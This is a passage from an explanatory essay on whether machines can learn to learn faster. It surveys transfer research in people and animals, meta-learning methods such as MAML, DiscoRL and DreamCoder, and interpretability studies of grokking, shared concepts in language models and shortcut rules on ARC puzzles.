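Smith and colleagues describe this as learning that "feeds back on itself", because names teach a child to attend to shape, and attention to shape makes further names easier to learn. That resembles compounding, and the second experiment is good evidence that the general rule leads to faster learning. But the researchers did not test whether the extra names led the children to another general rule that sped up their learning again. A child who already attends to shape can't gain much more from the shape rule itself.

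### Practice that does not carry over

Many nineteenth-century educators believed that learning Latin or mathematics trained the mind as a whole. To test such beliefs, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, measured people's performance on one task, trained them on another, and then measured the first again. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s* until they were much faster, and were then tested on marking other words. In another, with six people, Thorndike and Woodworth found that practice on one task improved performance on another only where the two had identical elements. Getting better at one task did not necessarily help people with similar tasks, and could even make them worse at those tasks.

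Modern researchers distinguish near transfer, where practice helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, where it helps with tasks only weakly related to the one practised. Many of their studies concern working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If exercises could enlarge it, people might reason better and learn more at school. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* pooled 41 studies with 2,375 children in total. The children got somewhat better at memory tests, and the more a test resembled the exercises, the more they improved.

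Memory training produces almost no far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those practised. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) analysed 50 studies of a commercial memory-training programme and found effects near zero on abilities such as attention and intelligence. For children with learning disabilities, Sala's group estimated a gain of 0.37 standard deviations on memory tasks and 0.02 on tasks less like the training. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* similarly reports small, lasting improvements in working memory but a very small and statistically doubtful effect on reasoning.

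*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) then combined the existing meta-analyses, including ones on chess, music and video games. No far transfer remained after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Some researchers still dispute this for music.

Early studies had looked more promising, partly because of their control groups. A child who takes chess lessons also gets a new teacher, extra attention and a reason to expect to do better. If the comparison group gets nothing, any benefit from these looks like an effect of chess. The apparent benefit shrinks when the other children do something equally engaging. Small samples also make the results less reliable, because only a large difference is statistically significant in a small study, and such a difference is often due to chance.

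These meta-analyses are strong evidence against far transfer of skill but weaker evidence about learning speed, because most of the tests measured how well people could do something after training, not how quickly they could learn something new. School results are more informative, because a child who learned faster should eventually know more, and Aksayli and colleagues found almost no benefit there either.

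### How both can be true

The speed-up is large among tasks that share structure, but it fades on other tasks. The rats learned slowly again in a new room, and the toddlers' training helped them learn object names but not other words. People also speed up across similar tasks. Thomas (1999), in *"Learning to Learn" in the 1940s*, cites a 1937 experiment in which people memorized nonsense syllables faster and faster over 16 lists.

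Thorndike's theory allows for this. He counted methods and general principles among the elements that two tasks could share, so a shared element could be quite abstract. But the theory is hard to test on its own, because anyone can explain a success by saying the tasks must have had something in common. It becomes useful only when an experimenter specifies the common element beforehand, as Smith and colleagues did with shape.

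Practising one task can also fail to help with a similar one. In 1890 the psychologist William James reported that practice at memorising *Paradise Lost* had not made him better at memorising French poetry. Perhaps an educated adult had already learned whatever two poems could teach about memorising verse, whereas nonsense syllables were new to almost everyone. Similarly, a few weeks of memory training may add little to years of varied experience, so its failure to improve general ability does not mean that those years had no effect.

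### From animals to machines

The experiments make it very plausible that a machine could learn faster once it has learned patterns that its next task shares, but they give little support to the idea that it would learn every kind of task faster. A machine may still benefit on a wider range of tasks than the animals and people in these experiments did. A rat in Tse's experiment knew one arena, and a child in a memory study practised a few games. A language model trains on text about almost every subject people write about, so there will be far fewer tasks that are completely unlike anything in its training.

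The numbers from animal experiments are harder to apply to machines. Animals start with evolved senses and instincts, and young animals' brains are still growing, so the number of trials they need is a poor guide to how much data a model needs. Each of these animals also kept the same brain throughout, so Harlow's plateau has no bearing on whether people or machines can keep building better learners from one generation to the next.

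The experiments are most useful as a guide to testing machines. If a model gets quicker over a series of similar puzzles, it may have learned a general rule, or it may only have learned which features to attend to, as Medin's simulated monkey did. An experimenter can find out by changing the puzzles so that the rule still works but attending to the same features no longer helps. First tries are worth recording as well as second ones, because only the first tries showed what the scent-trained rats had missed.

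## Can a machine be trained to learn faster?

Harlow's monkeys became faster learners as a side effect of solving puzzles for food. An engineer can train a machine directly for learning speed by giving it a little practice on a new task, measuring how well it does afterwards, and changing it so that the same practice would have produced a better result. This method, called meta-learning, has two loops. The inner loop learns a single task, such as telling five unfamiliar kinds of animal apart from one photograph of each. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks and adjusts the learner according to the results.

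How far this supports the argument for compounding depends on how much computation and data the outer loop needs, whether the learner still learns quickly on tasks unlike those it trained on, and whether the outer loop ever speeds up.

### Learning a good starting point

A neural network usually begins training with random weights. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed a way to find starting weights that let a network learn a new task in a few steps of ordinary training. Their method, MAML, works with any model that learns by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights to reduce error.

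Let θ stand for the starting weights and Lᵢ(θ) for the network's error on task i with those weights. For each task in a batch, the inner loop takes a few examples and makes one training step:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The gradient, ∇Lᵢ(θ), is a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Subtracting it lowers the error, and α sets the size of the step. The result, θᵢ′, is a version of the network adapted to task i. MAML then tests each adapted version on fresh examples of its task, adds up the errors, and changes the starting weights:

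θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here β is the outer loop's step size. The sum adds up the adapted networks' errors, and the gradient measures how those errors change with the starting weights. The outer loop therefore favours starting weights that give low errors after one training step, even if they give high errors before it.

A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies its input by p and then by q. The correct output is the input in the first task and minus the input in the second. The weights start at p = 0 and q = 1, so the output is always 0. The inner loop gets one example, with an input of 1, and α is 1/8. On the first task, the squared error is (pq − 1)², which gives a gradient of −2 for p and 0 for q. The step raises p to 0.25 and doesn't change q, so the network now outputs 0.25 instead of 1. On the second task, it outputs −0.25 after one step instead of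 −1.

A larger q would have made both errors smaller, so the outer loop raises q, to 1.15 if β is 0.1. Over many rounds, q settles at 2. One step then takes p to 0.5 on the first task and to −0.5 on the second, so the outputs, p × q, are 1 and −1, both exactly right.

Before any practice, the network is no more skilled at the new starting point than at the old one, since it gives 0 for every input at both. But it learns faster from the new one. It can even learn in one step to triple its input, although neither training task involved tripling. The meta-training doesn't help it learn to add one to its input, because no values of p and q would let it do that.

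Finn and colleagues trained a larger network on sine waves of varying height and position. After meta-training, it could adapt to a new wave from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the range, it could predict the shape of the curve in the other half, so it had learned that such curves repeat. A network trained on the same waves in the ordinary way could not do this, because different waves have different values at the same input, and training on them all had not given it a useful starting point.

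They also tested MAML on photographs of five kinds of object that were new to the network. After training on one picture of each kind, MAML classified 48.7 per cent of further pictures correctly, while a network with ordinary pretraining classified 28.9 per cent correctly. Guessing would give 20 per cent. With five pictures of each kind, the scores were 63.1 and 49.8 per cent. The lead shrank with more data, as it did in Thrun's experiment.

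The outer update takes a lot of computation because it involves the gradient of a gradient. When Finn and colleagues left that part out, the computation ran about a third faster and the score barely changed.

In all these tests, the new tasks were similar to the training tasks. The new waves were still sine waves, and the new photographs came from the same collection as the old ones. Such learners often do poorly when new tasks differ more from those they trained on. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* cites tests in which leading methods usually struggled to adapt to an unseen robotic manipulation task after training on ten or even 45 others.

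### Learning the learning rule

MAML improves the starting point but keeps a hand-written rule for changing the weights. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, experts have designed many such rules. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind project in which a machine discovered a rule for changing the weights.

The rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for how likely each action should have been and what the agent should have predicted. In the inner loop, agents adjust their weights to bring their outputs closer to these targets. The rule starts out random, so the first targets are useless. In the outer loop, a large population of agents plays many games under the same rule, and the system calculates how to change the rule so that they would score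 higher. The designers left the meaning of some predictions open. By the end of training, some of these predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

The team used 57 Atari games to discover the first version of the rule, Disco57. They then stopped changing the rule and used it to train new agents on two other collections of games, one of which had randomly generated levels. For a second version, Disco103, they added those collections to the games used for discovery. They tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were new to both. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks and got stronger as they added more games and more varied ones.

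Each new agent started with a better learning rule but no skill from earlier games. DiscoRL is therefore unusually clean evidence that a machine can acquire learning speed separately from skill, and that the speed can carry over to new games. Such a rule doesn't have to come from complex games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had earlier described one that was learned only on toy problems but also worked, to some extent, on Atari games.

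The advantage depends on the conditions, though. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents on six tasks, using Disco103 for some agents and DQN, a rule people designed about a decade earlier, for others. After four million steps of play, DQN was ahead on four of the six tasks. Four of the tasks were Atari games, the kind of game used to discover Disco103, but the agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of images. They also had much simpler networks and far less training time than the agents in the original tests. How well a discovered rule works may therefore depend on the kind of agent as well as the kind of game. These results are a reason for caution, but they are not firm, because the study used only five agents per task and one learning rate for Disco103.

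Gaspard also tried to discover a new rule from sixteen games that random neural networks had generated. Such games could provide almost unlimited training tasks. On four generated games outside the training set, the new rule closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN. The gain was smaller on the six human-designed tasks, where the new rule did better than an untrained rule every time but never matched DQN. Gaspard ran the discovery only once, on a small budget.

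Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's specialised AI chips. Gaspard estimates that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play. If a rule like that saved each new agent 100 million steps, the savings would equal the steps used to discover it after about 340 training runs. That isn't many for a rule that anyone can copy, and the team has released Disco103 publicly. But discovery takes so much computation that it's hard to know how reliable it is. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) ran each method only once because of the computation required, which it calls standard procedure in the field.

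### Learning without changing the weights

A network with some memory of its recent inputs can learn a new task while its weights stay fixed. For example, a network might be shown marbles from a bag one at a time and predict each colour in advance. In the outer loop, training on thousands of one-colour bags adjusts the weights until they encode the rule that the marbles in a bag match. In the inner loop, the trained network needs only one marble from a new bag to predict the rest. It stores that bag's colour in its temporary internal activity, and its weights don't change.

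Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues built an early network on this principle in 2001. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes such training as giving a network a "prior" over tasks. In Bayesian terms, a prior is what a learner expects before it sees any data.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported in-context learning in GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text. Ordinary text contains many small learning problems. For example, invented names recur throughout a novel, and the first few lines of a list show its format. A network predicts such passages better if it can learn from their beginnings, so pretraining can serve as an outer loop even if nobody designed it as one.

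Researchers have identified part of the mechanism. Modern language models are transformers, networks with components called attention heads that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvath Pell. When the model reads "Pell", one head attaches a record that the previous word was "Zorvath". When "Zorvath" appears again, a second head, called an induction head, searches for a word with that record, finds "Pell", and makes it more likely as the next word. This works even for names that never appeared in training, because it depends on the repetition and not on the particular words. But copying alone can't explain how a model works out a new numerical rule, for example.

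### How varied must the training be?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied this with small transformers and numerical tasks. Each task had eight hidden numbers. An example had eight random inputs and one output. The output was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its matching hidden number, plus noise. The transformer read up to sixteen examples from a task and predicted each output from the examples before it. The researchers varied how many different sets of hidden numbers appeared in training but kept the total amount of training the same.

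Such a network has two good strategies. It can memorise all the sets of hidden numbers from training and check which one fits the current examples. This does as well as any strategy can on the training tasks but fails when the hidden numbers are new. Alternatively, it can treat any set of numbers as possible and estimate the current ones from the examples. This is slightly less accurate on the training tasks but works equally well on new ones. The second strategy is more abstract, like the conclusion that helped with the green marble.

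With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorised them, and it did badly on new tasks. It improved as the number of tasks grew, and by about 32,000 it did almost as well on new tasks as the best possible method. With up to 16,384 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks pushed the transformer towards memorising, but from 32,768 tasks it made the transformer better at new ones, even though memorising would have given a lower training error.

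This is strong evidence that enough variety can lead a network to learn a general method that works on cases it has never seen. When Raventós and colleagues doubled the count of hidden numbers to 16 and then to 32, the variety needed only roughly doubled each time, although the range of possible tasks grew exponentially.

The new tasks, which the researchers call "fundamentally new", were all still sums of multiplied inputs, so the experiment did not test whether the network could learn a different kind of relationship. The threshold is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows how to divide a library of text into tasks and count them. Once a network matches the best possible method, more training can't make it learn these tasks any faster.

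### Learning to combine new words

People who learn a new verb, such as "skip", can immediately understand "skip twice" or "skip backwards". In the 1980s, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability to combine familiar parts systematically. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer to do this and compared its performance with people's.

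The test used an invented language whose instructions stood for rows of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "fep" meant three of whatever came before it, so "wif fep" meant three green circles. "Kiki" swapped the order of the parts on either side of it. Twenty-five people studied fourteen examples and then interpreted ten new instructions. They were right 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent.

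Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising their meanings didn't help. The network had to learn to work out meanings from examples, and it did this in the final test with its weights fixed.

The close match between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human-like mistakes at roughly the rate people made them. When they took the network's best answers instead of sampling, the network from the most systematic of ten training runs got everything right.

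In a standard test called SCAN, a network sees a single example of the command "jump" and must then carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer trained in the ordinary way got 99.3 per cent of these instructions wrong, while one trained by meta-learning got 0.2 per cent wrong.

But the meta-trained network failed every time SCAN required longer outputs than it had trained on. It also failed completely on three new types of sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new learning problem resembles those in the outer loop, but that it won't by itself let a standard network handle different kinds of problems. Their network handled many longer instructions in the invented language, so better training tasks might extend its range.

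The network trained many times over on as many as 2.4 million examples, up to 24 from each language, before it could learn a new language from fourteen examples. The people needed about 23 minutes on average, although they had been learning and using real languages since infancy.

### Building abstractions from abstractions

In all these systems, the outer loop makes the inner loop faster, but the outer loop's own method doesn't improve. MAML uses the same update rule on its last batch of tasks as on its first. Once the outer loop stops, the inner loop stops getting faster too, so a fixed DiscoRL rule should train the hundredth new agent no faster than the first.

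DreamCoder, a system that learns by writing programs, comes closer to the full argument because the products of one round become materials for the next. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe how it works. For each task, the system receives a few examples, such as some lists and their sorted versions, and has to find a program that fits them. It begins with a small library of basic functions and repeats three steps:

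1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most promising combinations of library functions first.
2. It compresses its solutions. It rewrites them in equivalent forms to expose shared parts, and adds a part to the library if this makes the library and the solutions shorter overall.
3. It trains a search guide, a neural network that predicts from a task's examples which functions the solution will use. Half the training material comes from solved tasks, and half from practice problems that the system makes by combining library functions at random.

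Suppose the system has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. The programs may look different, but both can be rewritten to contain the same function, which applies some operation to each item in turn. Programmers call this function "map". Once it is in the library, the system can use it in a single step.

DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building new functions from ones it had already learned. It first learned "filter", which keeps only the items in a list that pass some test. It used filter to build "maximum", which finds the largest number, because a number is the largest if filtering the list for anything greater leaves nothing. It then used maximum to build a function that finds the nth largest number. With that function, it could sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on.

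The finished sorting program uses five function calls, and the system found it in less than ten minutes of searching. Written with only the original functions, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. Without the intermediate abstractions, the system could not have learned the task.

They measured the overall gain on text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." after seeing "Alan Turing" become "A.T.". Before learning, DreamCoder solved four of 108 test problems (3.7 per cent) within ten minutes each. After learning from 128 other tasks, it solved 86 (79.6 per cent). The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40, but the first average covers very few problems, so the rise in the number solved is better evidence. The gain in learning speed was in computation, since each task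 came with no fewer examples than before.

DreamCoder also provides some evidence of the causal link that compounding requires. Ellis and colleagues compared the full system's libraries with those of versions that lacked the search guide. The full system solved more tasks and built deeper libraries, meaning ones with more layers of functions built on other functions. Deeper libraries were also correlated with more solved tasks. So faster search helped the system find better abstractions, and those abstractions made the next search easier. This is close to the test for compounding proposed for the species-naming program.

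Even so, the improvement levelled off within about twenty rounds. One reason is that the sets of tasks were small. In drawing and tower-building, DreamCoder came to solve nearly all the test problems, which left little room to improve. A growing library can also slow the search, because it adds functions to choose from at each step. The number of programs to search is roughly the number of functions raised to the power of the program's length. With ten functions and a solution six steps long, that is 10⁶, or a million. If ten new functions cut the solution to three steps, the number falls to 20³, or 8,000. But if the same cut takes 190 new functions, the number rises to 200³, or eight million. The search guide limits the number of programs to search by ruling out most functions at each step, so the library can keep growing usefully only if the guide keeps improving too.

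Abstractions are reused most widely within a single subject. Given data that obeyed 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, DreamCoder learned 93 per cent of them in eight rounds. It first built tools for handling vectors, then a general inverse-square pattern that helped it learn both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. But people had chosen the laws and supplied suitable data for each one. Ellis and colleagues also trained the system separately in each domain, so their results don't show whether a library of abstractions for editing text would help it learn to build towers faster.

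Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. When the system started from a much more basic set of functions, it took about five days on 64 processors to learn to solve twenty introductory programming exercises, and it reinvented map, filter and other standard tools in the process. The system did not change the methods its designers had written for compressing solutions and training the guide. To improve those too, a system would have to change its own learning procedure, which is one aim of recent agents that rewrite their own code.

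## Do current models learn abstract patterns or many particular ones?

DreamCoder stores the abstractions it learns as functions in a library that people can read. A language model instead stores what it knows in billions of weights, and people can't tell from its answers alone how it reached them. A model that correctly adds up coins, chickens and kilometres may use one method of addition for all of them, a separate method for each, or a large set of rules of thumb that happen to cover the questions people ask.

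Researchers test the argument's first premise, that machines can learn abstract patterns, by looking inside a network for a single mechanism that works across different surface forms. They also test the network on cases where a shortcut would fail. For example, if the cows in its training photographs all stand on grass, researchers need to test it on photographs of cows elsewhere to see whether it has learned to recognise cows or grass.

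### A network that memorised first

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small networks on small sets of artificial problems. Some of the networks fitted their training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on other problems of the same kind. When training continued on the same examples, their scores on the other problems eventually rose to 100 per cent. The researchers called this delayed success grokking. It took more training when there were fewer examples.

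One such problem is modular addition, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 7 is 4. A network could memorise the answer to every pair of numbers, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out from the weights of small transformers that they had learned a general method. The network treats each number as a rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 would be a turn of 270 degrees and 7 a turn of 210. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn and another 120, so the hand points to 4. The network combines the turns with trigonometric identities such as

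cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

This works for pairs that never appeared in training.

Although the test score rises suddenly, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method behind it develops gradually. The network first memorised its examples, then built the general method, and finally removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of AI models, describes one explanation. Training often includes weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller. A memorised table needs more weight for every case it holds, while the general method needs the same amount however many cases there are, so with enough examples weight decay favours the general method. Researchers used this explanation to predict that a network could also lose the general method if it went on training with too few examples, and experiments confirmed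 the prediction.

Grokking is very good evidence that a network can replace particular answers with a general method, because both the weights and the test scores show the change. It is a less reliable guide to how large models learn. The long delay before the network generalizes depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in networks that handled images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that did arithmetic. Modular addition also has a small, fixed set of possible questions, such as the 144 pairs of numbers on a 12-hour clock.

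A harder test is whether a network can handle problems larger or more complex than any it trained on. Chang and Bisk argue in *Learning Model Successors* (2025) that networks trained in the standard way tend to fail this test. Networks that have learned to count small sets often can't count larger ones, and networks that check whether brackets match often fail when the brackets nest more deeply than in training. Children first learn to count a few objects case by case, but then realise that counting can go on forever. Chang and Bisk think networks need a new way of learning to do the same, and that more data or bigger models won't be enough.

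### Shared concepts and symbols in language models

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller language models, for the opposite of "small" in several languages. They tracked the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

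Larger models shared more between languages, with Claude 3.5 Haiku sharing more than twice the proportion of its features that a smaller model did. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that newer generations of models also had a higher proportion of neurons that several languages shared, and that switching these off did more damage than switching off neurons that served only one language. This trend followed a model's generation more closely than its number of weights, so better training seems to matter as well as size.

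Shared features show that a model can represent one meaning across different words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for something more abstract, a rule that holds whatever the words mean. Llama3-70B, an openly available language model, was given short sequences such as "cup river cup" and "moon salt moon", followed by "glass tiger". The next word should be "glass", because each sequence has the form ABA. In other prompts the form was ABB. The model got 95 per cent right, and it couldn't rely on familiar associations because the words were random.

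Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each sequence and label them by role, as A or B. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the earlier sequences to predict which role comes next. Later heads then find the word that has this role in the current sequence. Ordinary induction heads look for an earlier appearance of the same word, so they could not produce the answer here, because "tiger" had not appeared before. The heads that predicted roles were mostly not induction heads.

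To check that the model used these heads, the researchers copied their activity from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt with the same words. This pushed the model towards the answer that the ABB rule would give. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when they switched off these heads first, but when they started with the least relevant heads, they had to switch off almost every head in the model to get the same result.

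These interventions make the study stronger evidence than a mere match between internal activity and a concept. But the study tested only two very simple rules, in one model from 2024. The heads' output also still carried some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

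### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model can predict very well without finding the general law behind its data. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also find Newton's law.

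Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it 1 per cent of the true values for our solar system. A network that already represented gravity should have learned this quickly, but the forces this one predicted were badly wrong.

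In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. The same search did find Newton's law when the learner received the true masses, positions and velocities.

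Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with the board game Othello. They took networks that could predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had lost some of the information about the board that they didn't need for predicting legal moves. Networks that relied more on the true board did better on new tasks that depended on it, such as working out which player had more pieces.

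Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its designers had set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so it represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud, which made it very hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

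Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to its training inputs, so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. The new network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the planet's most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

This reply convincingly counters the idea that transformers can't discover such laws. But it also confirms that accurate prediction does not lead a network to the deepest pattern in its data. A network given a long record of past positions can continue the ellipse without learning the law of gravity. The restriction that changed this happened to suit Newton's physics, in which a planet's next position depends only on where it has just been. Liu and colleagues consider that a simple and general assumption, and it is much weaker than building in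 the law itself. Still, a scientist who didn't know the law might not have known to impose it. Baxter met the same difficulty with the hyper-bias, which someone has to choose before learning starts.

The ellipse is an abstract pattern too, because it describes the orbit of every planet in the simulation, but it is less useful than gravity for any task other than predicting orbits. So a network can learn a pattern that is abstract enough for its training task but not for a different one.

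### One concept or several copies of it?

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that standard training often produces what they call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means a network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as separate methods for adding pencils and adding chickens. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another.

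Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from two networks that draw the same skull. Each network receives the position of a point and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, usually with no final goal. The researchers trained the second to copy the first one's picture, and the two pictures looked identical.

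The networks were very different inside. The Picbreeder network represented the skull's symmetry from its early layers, and changing a single weight could make the skull wink or open its mouth. The trained network handled the left and right sides separately until its last layer, and changing any weight only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning may explain the difference. Symmetry appeared in the Picbreeder network's ancestry long before the skull did, so later pictures could build on it. Language models are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so they might develop one kind of arithmetic for calculus and another for everything else.

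Some behaviour of language models fits the idea that they learn many particular patterns. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, however, its successor GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but not the words in those positions in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude added 36 and 59 partly with a rule of thumb about numbers "around 40" and "around 50". Anthropic's research found shared concepts in Claude as well as patchwork methods like this one.

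Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained skull network when they looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once. This counts against the objection that the network is orderly but looking at one neuron at a time hides the order. They accept that more data could solve the problem, perhaps through something like grokking. It may have done so for GPT-4, but they point out that GPT-4 could also give correct answers if it had simply learned more separate methods. They add that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where general patterns would be most valuable.

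The skull network is weak evidence about language models, because a network that only has to draw one picture gains little from learning that skulls are symmetrical. Similarly, when Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on numerical tasks, the transformers memorised the tasks if there were few and learned a general method if there were many. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many different skulls, which would be a fairer test.

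In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against entanglement. They trained small transformers on sequences produced jointly by five hidden processes. At each step, the five outputs were merged into a single symbol, with no indication that there were five processes. A network could track every combination of the processes' states, which would take 242 dimensions of internal activity, or track each process separately, which would take only ten. The networks used about ten dimensions, even when they had room for all 242. When the processes were not fully independent, the networks still began by separating them, although this made their predictions slightly worse.

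So transformers have some tendency to represent independent things separately, at least in small networks with artificial data. But the experiment does not address fracture, because it did not test whether a network would learn the same process twice if that process appeared in two different settings.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Chollet's test of abstract reasoning, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. After OpenAI's o3 model did very well on ARC, Beger, Yi and colleagues asked in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) whether such models were using the rules that the designers intended.

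Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 got 25 per cent of these puzzles right. Beger and colleagues found that o3 got about 76 per cent right and people 73 per cent. They also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 per cent of people's.

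The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and many of the unintended rules depended on those digits. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the digits that occurred least often and chose the second smallest of them. This gave the right answer, but it might not have if the designers had numbered the colours differently.

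The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people saw pictures and might have used similar shortcuts if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this. Their main point is that a high score does not prove that a model has understood the intended concepts. They also could not classify the rules for about 19 per cent of people's correct answers. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but in more than 90 per cent of the cases they checked, the answer followed from the stated rule.

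Scores can also make a model look worse at abstraction than it is. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved 29 per cent of them but described the intended rule for 40 per cent. It had often found the abstract pattern but failed to draw the grid correctly.

Newer models still seem to depend partly on surface details. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the puzzles with punctuation marks and other symbols, which left the logic unchanged. The model's average score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the original ARC and from 23 to 15 per cent on its harder successor. The researchers think the model had become too used to the digits in training. Unfamiliar symbols might also be harder to process. But the model kept most of its score on the original test, so its success there can't all have come from rules about digits.

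Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale*, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids, while the slightly larger Qwen3-32B from the previous generation solved 10.5 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent.

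For about 70 per cent of the puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B got some of the ten grids right and others wrong. A model that either fully understood a puzzle's rule or had no idea would usually get all ten right or none. Qwen3.5-27B may have learned an incomplete rule, but it may also have known the rule and made slips, because a single wrong cell counted as a failure. The puzzles themselves were probably not the cause, since at least one model solved each of the ten grids for 69 per cent of them.

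The same model's internal activity did reflect abstract similarities. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than puzzles that required different ones. This held in 73 per cent of comparisons (chance would give 50), and in 72 per cent when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Unlike Yang and colleagues, who studied Llama3-70B, they have not yet shown that the model uses these similarities to find its answers.

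More examples can make a network much more likely to learn the full rule. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved all ten test grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles with three examples of each, and for 58 per cent with 24 examples, which was more than any of the language models.

### How far the first premise holds

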